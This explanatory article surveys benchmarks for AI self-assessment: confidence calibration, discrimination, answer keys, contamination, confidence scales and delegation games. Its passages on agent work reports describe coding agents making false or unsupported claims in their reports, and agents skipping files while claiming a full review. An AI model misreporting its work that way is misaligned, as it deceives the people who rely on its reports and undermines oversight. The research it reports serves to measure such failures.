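# Benchmarks for an AI system's self-assessment and adaptive learning, and the human judgement they rely on

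## What is being tested, and how a test is put together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's performance on them. Most benchmarks for language models (AI systems that read and write text) produce one main figure, the share of tasks the system gets right. In a self-assessment benchmark, the tester also collects the system's report on its own performance, such as a statement that it is 80% sure of an answer, and compares that report with the result. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) treats answering correctly and monitoring whether an answer is correct as separate capacities, and notes that standard benchmarks measure only the first.

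The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one gives low confidence on its wrong answers, its user knows which answers to check. If the other sounds equally sure of every answer, its user can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong. An agent is a language model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The problem is worse with agents because the person who set one a long job often reads only its closing report.

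Much of this research is labelled metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the term for language models. Researchers use it for confidence scores, for revising an answer after feedback and for much in between. Self-assessment, a narrower term, means a system's report on its own performance, whatever internal process produced it.

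### Kinds of self-assessment

The simplest kind is confidence in an answer. The system answers a question and gives a probability that the answer is right.

A forecast is made before the attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. The researchers had to turn off hidden step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, because a model that reasons first can work out the whole solution before giving its estimate, and is then reviewing finished work instead of forecasting.

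A system can also report on its progress during a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of success at 25%, 50% and 75% of a coding agent's steps. The estimates came from a second agent built on the same model, which read the first agent's record. It is debatable whether this is still self-assessment, but it does keep the model's ability fixed while varying the information it receives. Confidence fell in 97% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was nearly useless as a warning.

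An agent that claims to have finished a task usually gives no probability that it succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, the agent ends an attempt by declaring success or failure, and a separate verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. An overclaim is a declared success on a failed attempt, and an underclaim is a declared failure on a successful one. Reports in ordinary work are less structured, and they can be wrong in their details. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They treat the accuracy of the report separately from the success of the work, because an agent can describe an unfinished task truthfully or misdescribe a task it completed.

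Some tests measure whether a model can locate an error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an error exists, locating it and repairing it, and measures each separately. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model has to identify the first wrong step in its own reasoning. If it picks a later step, the reasoning it keeps still contains the original mistake.

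Finally, a system can abstain by refusing to answer or declining a task. This choice expresses a self-assessment, but it depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models work contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure, so accepting made sense only if the chance of success was above 50%. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers in this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, point out that "I don't know" usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is the better policy.

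### Why learning belongs in the same test

Adaptive learning is improvement in a system's behaviour caused by experience or feedback after deployment, once people are using it. The system's weights, the numbers set by training, may or may not change. A model can also do better simply because its input includes a record of its past attempts.

A model has to notice an error before it can correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) documents a "blind spot" in language models, which often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside. The blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text helped models correct it, so the weakness lay at least partly in starting a correction. A benchmark that recorded only final answers could not have distinguished a failure to start a correction from an inability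 to make one.

A model's confidence should change when its ability does. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training includes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" partway through. Its confidence when asked for the capital of France should be higher afterwards. A method for estimating confidence that has learned only which questions tend to be hard will keep giving the old figure. It may still score well, because a model retains most of its knowledge from one stage to the next.

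A model's behaviour can also improve without its self-assessment improving, which is the strongest reason to record both. In the contract experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could still see its earlier attempts and their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, learned to accept about half of the contracts, which was the right proportion, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious about all the contracts, but no better at telling which ones it could fulfil. Someone who saw only the profits might have concluded that the model had come to know itself better, and would have missed the useful change in behaviour if they had seen only the confidence scores.

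### The four parts of a test

Every test of this sort has a task, a report, an outcome and a baseline. In an invented example, a tester asks a system 100 questions and, after each answer, asks for the probability that the answer is right. The system only ever gives one of two probabilities.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
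| All | 100 | 68 | 32 |

Whoever builds a test chooses its questions, and that choice can determine the result in advance. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human confidence, warns of "deceptive" items, which most people get wrong while feeling sure, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a short test has too many of these items, most people cannot be perfectly calibrated on it.

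The percentages are the report. A person decides how to word the question, what scale to use and when to ask. These choices can change the result. When Kaddour and colleagues told a reviewing agent to look for bugs in a proposed code change, instead of asking whether the change was correct, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points.

The outcomes in the columns of right and wrong answers rest on human labels, which are people's decisions about what counts as success, made case by case or built into an answer key. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, where it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant "precipitation" to include a trace of less than a hundredth of an inch. The definition affected how well calibrated the same forecasts appeared. If traces counted as rain, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but the twelve-hour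 forecasts were too low. If traces did not count, the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated, but the six-hour forecasts were too high.

Tests of agents involve the same kind of decision. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents sets of files to review and used the log of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent had received a single line unique to it. A rule that required the agent to read the whole file would have found more incomplete runs. A language model then judged what each final response claimed, and people need to check that judgement too.

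In the invented case, errors in the answer key would distort the result in a similar way. If the key marked six correct answers as wrong among the 60 given at 90% confidence, the true number of correct answers would be 54, or exactly 90%. The system's stated confidence would have been accurate, but the key would have made it look overconfident.

A baseline is a simpler predictor, or a control condition, that the system must beat for its result to be meaningful. The tester has to choose one that a system could not match by luck or by a trivial rule. For the 100 questions, an obvious candidate is a predictor that gives the same probability every time. In a test of learning, the control might be the same system doing the same later tasks without the earlier feedback, since otherwise easier later tasks would be mistaken for improvement.

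### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

The base rate is the share of all answers or tasks that the system gets right, here 68 in 100. It depends on the questions as well as the system, so a harder set would lower it.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. The system in the example is overconfident in both groups. It got 48 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence, instead of about 54, and 20 of 40 right at 60% confidence, instead of about 24. One wrong answer at 90% confidence would not show miscalibration, because calibration is a property of many reports taken together.

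Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the system uses. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it sensitivity, the term common in psychology. The example shows some discrimination, because the answers given 90% were right more often than those given 60%. The separation is far from complete, with 12 wrong answers at 90% and 20 right ones at 60%. If the system had given 70% and 50% instead, its calibration would change but its discrimination would stay the same.

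Neither property guarantees the other. A system that gave 68% on every one of the 100 questions would be perfectly calibrated over the set, but a user could not use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. How well calibrated a system looks also depends on the base rate of success. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, when reviewing finished code, gave an average estimate of 77% on tasks where the true success rate was 22%. The same estimates could have looked well calibrated on much easier tasks.

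### From weather forecasts to language models

Meteorologists were the first to work on this problem. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to each prediction to show how confident the forecaster was. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, of his 1,951 predictions, those he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time and those he marked "doubtful" came true 78.7% of the time. Cooke's numbers ranked his predictions well, but they were not probabilities, so they gave no predicted frequency to compare with these results.

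Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for probability forecasts. He wanted it to give forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. He compared forecasters with someone who gives the same climatological probability every day, and he warned that forecasts can closely match observed frequencies without being useful. He thought the most useful forecasts were those close to 0 or 1.

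Psychologists studied the question in the laboratory. In a 1957 experiment, Joe Adams flashed words at ten people and told them that about X% of the responses they made with X% confidence should be correct. A year later, Adams and Adams showed 14 people their own calibration records after each of five sessions. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by 48%, while it grew by 36% for six people who did not see such records. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed this and later research and found overconfidence in most tasks. Weather forecasters were the notable exception, which the reviewers suspected was due to years of daily practice with probabilities.

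The usual starting point for language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. One of the two quantities they studied was P(True). A model answered a question, then was shown its answer with the choice of "True" or "False", and the probability it assigned to "True" served as its confidence. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right far more often on answers it put above 50% than on its answers overall. Calibration was poor when the model saw no worked examples first and improved when it did.

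P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question correctly, made before it considers any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the fraction that were right. On new trivia questions, the trained model ranked a question it could usually answer above one it could not about 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a story-completion task it had not trained on, the figure was 61%, and its probabilities were much too low. They also noted that a model might score well by learning how hard a question is for anyone, without any knowledge of itself. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is modest evidence of self-knowledge, and researchers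 still question whether such scores reflect self-knowledge or general question difficulty.

Methods have multiplied since then, but their use has not become routine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report had done so in 2023. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. They blame convention, because calculating a calibration score requires only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and most benchmarks in use can already provide both. They make an exception for open-ended writing, where many different responses are acceptable and there is no settled definition of "right".

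## Choosing questions and tasks whose outcomes can be checked

A self-assessment benchmark needs outcomes that testers can check, and how they check them limits what the benchmark can measure. They can use an answer key written by people, a calculation, a question that nobody could answer, or a future event. All four need human judgement, but at different points. Tests of agents often also use software tests or simulators, which have their own problems.

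### Answer keys written by people

An answer key can cover any subject in which people know the answers, but hard questions need expert authors. Nearly 1,000 experts worked on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Answer keys written by experts can still contain mistakes.

One person can write a smaller answer key. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, which the first author wrote without help from a language model. Each of four categories had 50 questions: spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, recall of a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that the author considered unknowable. Each model answered every question three times, choosing one of four options and giving a probability from 0 to 100% that its choice was right.

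The researchers used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A guesser who picks answers at random and always states 25% confidence is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it answered 55% of the questions correctly, because a wrong answer given with near certainty adds almost 1 to the total before averaging, while one given with 25% confidence adds only 0.0625.

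The word-recall questions had correct answers, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, but models from OpenAI and Google's Gemini 2.5 family refused many of them, mostly on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer at 25%, so that a model could not improve its score by refusing hard questions. This also means that the scores of the OpenAI and Gemini models partly reflect a policy on quoting books.

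### Answers that can be computed

Checking an arithmetic answer takes little human judgement once someone has written the question. In one ConfidenceBench item, the task is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to the nearest integer. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the answer is 85.

For some questions, a calculation can also give the probability that an answer is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval based on this idea. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

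For a guess of *k* and a margin of *r* years, the true probability is the sum of *S(i)* × *q(i)* over every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*. Here *S(i)* is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, given their current age, and *q(i)* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The values of *q(i)* come from US Social Security Administration life tables, and *S(i)* is the product of the yearly chances of survival, 1 − *q*.

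Widening the margin makes a question easier without changing its subject. With a margin of one year, the models gave an average confidence of 34.2% to guesses that had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5% to guesses that had a 92.0% chance. They were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. This may happen without any special bias if confidence follows accuracy only loosely, because confidence will then tend to stay near the middle when accuracy is very high or very low.

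LifeEval separates self-assessment from skill unusually well. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. The average confidence of those ten ranged from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8% for Claude Haiku 3, so they differed far more in confidence than in accuracy. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. LifeEval also gets more information from each question because it compares the model's estimate with a known probability. A single right or wrong answer shows little about whether an estimate of 35% was sensible.

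The known probability still depends on a human choice, in this case the use of a period life table for 2022, which applies that year's death rates to a whole lifetime. A man of 25 will live most of his life under different rates, so a probability calculated exactly from the table is still only approximate for him. Few of the questions people ask a language model have a computable probability.

### Questions nobody could answer

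A question that a system has no way to answer tests whether the system recognises its own ignorance. One of the "unknowable" questions in ConfidenceBench asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The author had checked the answer, but a model without access to the place would have to guess among four options, so the appropriate confidence seems to be 25%.

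The better models tended to give 25% as their confidence, but they were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe this as underconfidence and consider it safer than overconfidence in most uses. The questions may also have been easier to guess than their author thought. Some colours are more common than others for a kiosk, and a person who invents three wrong options can leave clues without noticing. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% of these items right, which is close to chance. A tester could remove the clues by asking about the result of a private dice roll, but then the system would only have to recognise that the outcome was random.

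AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), measures what a model does when it does not know the answer to a question. Its questions all have known answers, so it does not need unknowable ones. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

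These rates are easy to misread without the accuracy beside them. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate but was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, for a hallucination rate of 60%. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60, for a rate of 10%. Both have given six wrong answers, but the second is wrong in a larger share of its attempts, six of 46 compared with six of 96. The rate measures willingness to abstain, and because it uses no stated probabilities, it can't be used to tell whether a model is calibrated.

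### Forecasts settled by later events

A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by a certain date. Nobody knows the answer when the system makes its forecast, so the answer can't be in the training data. Forecasts also suit calibration tests because they are naturally expressed as probabilities.

The human judgement lies mostly in wording the question. Before the event, someone has to decide which source will settle it and how to treat borderline cases. In the Hartford rain forecasts, for example, counting or ignoring a trace of rain changed which forecasts looked well calibrated.

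To avoid waiting for outcomes, a tester can ask an older model about events that happened after its training ended. This fails if the model has a search tool that reaches later news, or if the developer has updated the model with more recent text.

Outcomes can depend on one another, too. If a system gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about 70 should happen, and any count from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable. If the events are wins for one party in 100 seats on the same election night, a late swing could shift most of the results in the same direction. The tester would then have much less evidence than 100 unrelated questions would provide.

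Question difficulty also changes between rounds. A Brier score from a quiet month cannot be compared with one from a month of surprises, so systems being compared need to forecast the same events on the same date with the same access to news. Even a good forecasting test leaves out much of what users want to know, including whether a system can tell that it has misremembered an established fact.

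### Difficulty and the number of wrong answers

If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, only two wrong answers are available to test whether it is less confident when it is wrong. The result can then depend on the confidence given to a single answer. If both wrong answers have the lowest confidence in the test, confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but if one of them has the highest instead, the separation is no better than chance.

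The two errors may not be real. A single mistake in the answer key could account for one of them. Chance also matters, because a model with a true error rate of 2% would make no errors in about 13% of such tests.

Michael and colleagues included a test like this in their question sets. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, answered 98.09% of 995 science questions correctly, which leaves about 19 errors. Its average confidence was only 82.65%, so it was underconfident on these easy questions. But 19 errors are too few to estimate precisely how well it could tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

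Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. By January 2026, models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in their paper on Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its main index because it was also saturated.

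HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, is now closer to a useful difficulty for self-assessment. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by Artificial Analysis, so a tester who also asked for its confidence would have about 320 wrong answers to study. The difficulty also varies somewhat, since the model got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions. This variation matters because of the hard-easy effect. LifeEval's models would have looked simply overconfident if it had used only the one-year margin, and too cautious if it had used only the 20-year margin.

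The quickest way to get more wrong answers is to keep the questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. For the physics test CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

Such filtering is reasonable in a test of ability, but it can distort a test of calibration. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and is right on 800 of them, which is perfect calibration. If a tester keeps all 200 questions that it got wrong and only 200 of those it got right, the model will be right on half of the new set. It will look overconfident by 30 percentage points, although the model has not changed. A tester can avoid this by making questions harder in a way fixed beforehand, such as adding steps to a calculation. Filtering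 with models that will not take the test also helps, though less if all the models have similar weaknesses.

Dropping questions after the test can change the difficulty too. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230 logic puzzles from a law-school admission test. If the hardest puzzles produced the most unusable answers, the remaining set was easier than the original.

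### Private questions and contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers enter a model's training data. It makes scores hard to interpret even when confidence and accuracy rise together. A model that has memorised an answer and is sure of it is well calibrated on that question, but may not be on questions it has never seen.

LifeEval was exposed to this problem because its life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning that accompanied each of about 8,300 responses. It found strong evidence that the responding model knew the tables in 22.3% of them and weak evidence in another 26.9%. Strong evidence appeared in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses but in none of Claude Haiku 3's. When they repeated their analysis on only the responses with no such evidence, they still found the hard-easy effect. This is reassuring, though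 the check could only detect knowledge that a model put in writing.

Private questions reduce the risk, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. When it revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also published a sample chosen to give results consistent with the private set's.

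A sample like this shows outsiders what the questions are like, but they still can't check the private ones for mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their test. A model's owner can also see private questions if the tester sends them to the owner's servers. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind trial of one possible solution. The company ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a cryptographically secured environment designed to keep both the test questions and the model's weights confidential, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*.

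### Questions that match the intended use

The same model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on what the tester asks. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's results in the study by Michael and colleagues, rounded to whole percentages.

| Question set | Average confidence | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 96% | 52% | +44 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 71% | 45% | +26 |
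| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 84% | +8 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 50% | 54% | −4 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 92% | 97% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 83% | 99% | −16 |

HaluEval (first row) gave the model answers, about half of them deliberately false, and presented them as the model's own earlier answers. The model was judging someone else's work, so a strict definition of self-assessment would exclude this result.

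Across all the question sets, the 11 models gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. More logic puzzles would probably have widened it, and more reading comprehension would have narrowed it. Someone choosing a system to review contracts therefore needs results on contracts about as difficult as the ones its users will give it.

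The question format should also match how people will use the system. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but unlike open questions from users, they show the right answer among the options and give a guesser a known chance of success.

### One run or every run

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. The tester has to decide whether the outcome is the result of one run, the share of runs that succeed, or success on every run.

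The choice of outcome should match what the system was asked to report. If the system gives a probability that a particular answer is right, the outcome is whether that answer was right, and other runs don't matter. A forecast made before any attempt is about the system's chance of success, so repeated runs, like those Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK), are a better check than a single run.

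Someone who wants to automate a routine task may care most that the system succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of reliability. Its 544 prompts are elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

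The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single run. When they had to be right on every run and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). All five scored 100% when one success across the repeated attempts was enough, so inconsistency explains their failures better than a complete lack of ability.

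A stated confidence can be right for one of these outcomes and wrong for another. If a system has a 97% chance of being right on each run, and its errors are independent, it has only an 89% chance of being right on four runs in a row, so a stated confidence of 97% would be too high for all four. Real errors are less evenly spread. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. A tester could turn the exam into a self-assessment benchmark by asking the system for its probability of success on one run and, separately, on all of them.

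However, each of its families began with a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Human reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. Rojas concludes that the best model still fails about one easy question in 13 on repeated tries, but that figure applies only to families selected this way. The failure rate on a random sample of easy questions could be much lower.

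Repeating a question also adds less evidence than asking a new one. ConfidenceBench collected 600 responses from each model by asking 200 questions three times each, so a badly worded question would have affected all three of its runs. Any margin of error for a model's performance on new questions of the same kind should be calculated from the 200 questions, with the three runs of each treated as a group.

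## Asking the system for its self-assessment

Once the questions are fixed, the tester can either ask the system directly for a self-assessment or offer it a choice, such as answering or passing, and infer its confidence from what it does.

### Before or after the answer

*CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence afterwards as different quantities. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence estimates how likely it is to solve that question. Afterwards it also has its reasoning and answer, so its confidence estimates whether that particular answer is right.

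*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence given before answering with confidence given afterwards, using 1,800 questions per subject area. Confidence given afterwards was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly every setting, though usually not by much. The largest gains were in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that are not apparent from the question. To get a true forecast from a reasoning model, a tester also has to stop it from solving the problem before it states its confidence.

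### Numbers, words and scales

A numerical confidence report is the easiest to score. A phrase such as "fairly confident" may suit readers better, but someone has to decide what frequency it stands for before anyone can check its calibration. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether the system's confidence is above some level, which the tester does not know unless the question states it.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) collected confidence reports from the same models in three formats, including a number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The researchers decided in advance that the reports should correlate at 0.60 or more if the formats measured one stable quantity. Every pair of formats fell well short of that, and one pair had a correlation of −0.07.

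*I-CALM* (2026) seems to contradict this, because changing the format or paraphrasing the prompt barely altered the Brier score of GPT-4o mini. Both results could be right, since two formats can produce the same average error while attaching high confidence to different questions. Model size may also matter, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models with 32 billion weights or fewer were less consistent when the wording changed. Small shifts matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent prompts moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

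The numerical scale itself affects the confidence a model reports. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the models strongly favoured round numbers. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

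Dai and Wang then repeated the test with other scales. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the best separation possible given its performance on the task. A value of 1 means no information is lost.

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
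| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Every model did best on the scale of 0 to 20. That scale has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a preference for round numbers may do less harm there. Some of the gain could also come from the measure, which divides reports into high and low confidence at 0.9 or 0.95 of the range. Those cutoffs are right beside 90 and 95, the values the models reported most often.

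All three scales put the six models in the same order, so the choice of scale matters less if every model uses the same one. Mixing scales can reverse a comparison. For example, Qwen3-235B scores higher on the 0 to 20 scale than LLaMA-4-Maverick does on the 0 to 100 scale. Unusual ranges work badly, because with a range of 0 to 73 the models still gave multiples of five at least 71% of the time. With a range of 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the range.

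### One reply or two, and one reading or several

If the system gives its answer and its confidence in one reply, the confidence clearly refers to that answer. Asking for the confidence afterwards in a separate request can't influence the answer, but the tester then has to show the system its original answer, because it might not give the same one again.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero to as much as 60% when the answer was presented as the model's own. A tester who pastes answers into a new conversation may therefore underestimate the overconfidence users will encounter.

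A single rating can also be noisy. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) collected repeated ratings for the same questions. Claude's ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.02 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but 0.13 on the scientific questions of GPQA. With a standard deviation of 0.13, a rating of 0.80 could easily have been 0.70. Averaging several ratings reduces this noise, but a user normally sees only one, and averaging doesn't correct a consistent tendency to give high numbers.

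### Token probabilities and agreement between answers

A tester can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. Longer answers are harder to interpret because the probability is split between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". A model could strongly favour an answer and still give each wording of it a low probability. Some companies do not release these probabilities.

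A tester can measure agreement for any system by asking it the same question repeatedly. If eight of ten replies match, the confidence is 80%. A person or another model has to decide which replies count as the same. Agreement is misleading when a model repeats a common misconception every time. It also fails when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a country that borders France might alternate between Spain, Italy and Belgium, all of them right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of right answers rose, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate while most methods, including agreement, gave it lower confidence.

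Both methods measure how strongly a model favours one reply over the alternatives, whereas stated confidence is a claim that the reply is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested whether each signal followed a model's decision to abstain more closely than it followed the correctness of the answer. Stated confidence followed the decision noticeably more closely in six or seven of eight cases, depending on its format, while a signal based on token probabilities did so in only two. Token probabilities may therefore be the better guide to which answers are right, but they can't show whether the confidence a model states to a user is accurate.

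### The Delegate Game

Animals can't state their confidence, but they can decline a difficult trial, so psychologists have used such choices to study what animals know about their own knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach to language models, using two games.

The Delegate Game starts with an ordinary test that records which questions the model gets right. The model then sees 50 other questions, with its own answers and a record of which ones an invented teammate got right. For each question after that, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can judge its own answers should mostly delegate questions it got wrong in the first test.

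A model could also do fairly well by delegating questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman controlled statistically for topic, question length and human difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The remaining effect was weak. Across 17 models from 2024 and 2025 and four sets of questions, the correlation between earlier correctness and the choice to answer never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced correctness with a measure of uncertainty based on token probabilities. Newer models generally did better. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

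Some of the failures had other causes. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering rather than delegating, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. When models answered a question themselves, their answer differed from the one they gave in the first test nearly 30% of the time, so the first test was an imperfect guide to what they would get right in the game.

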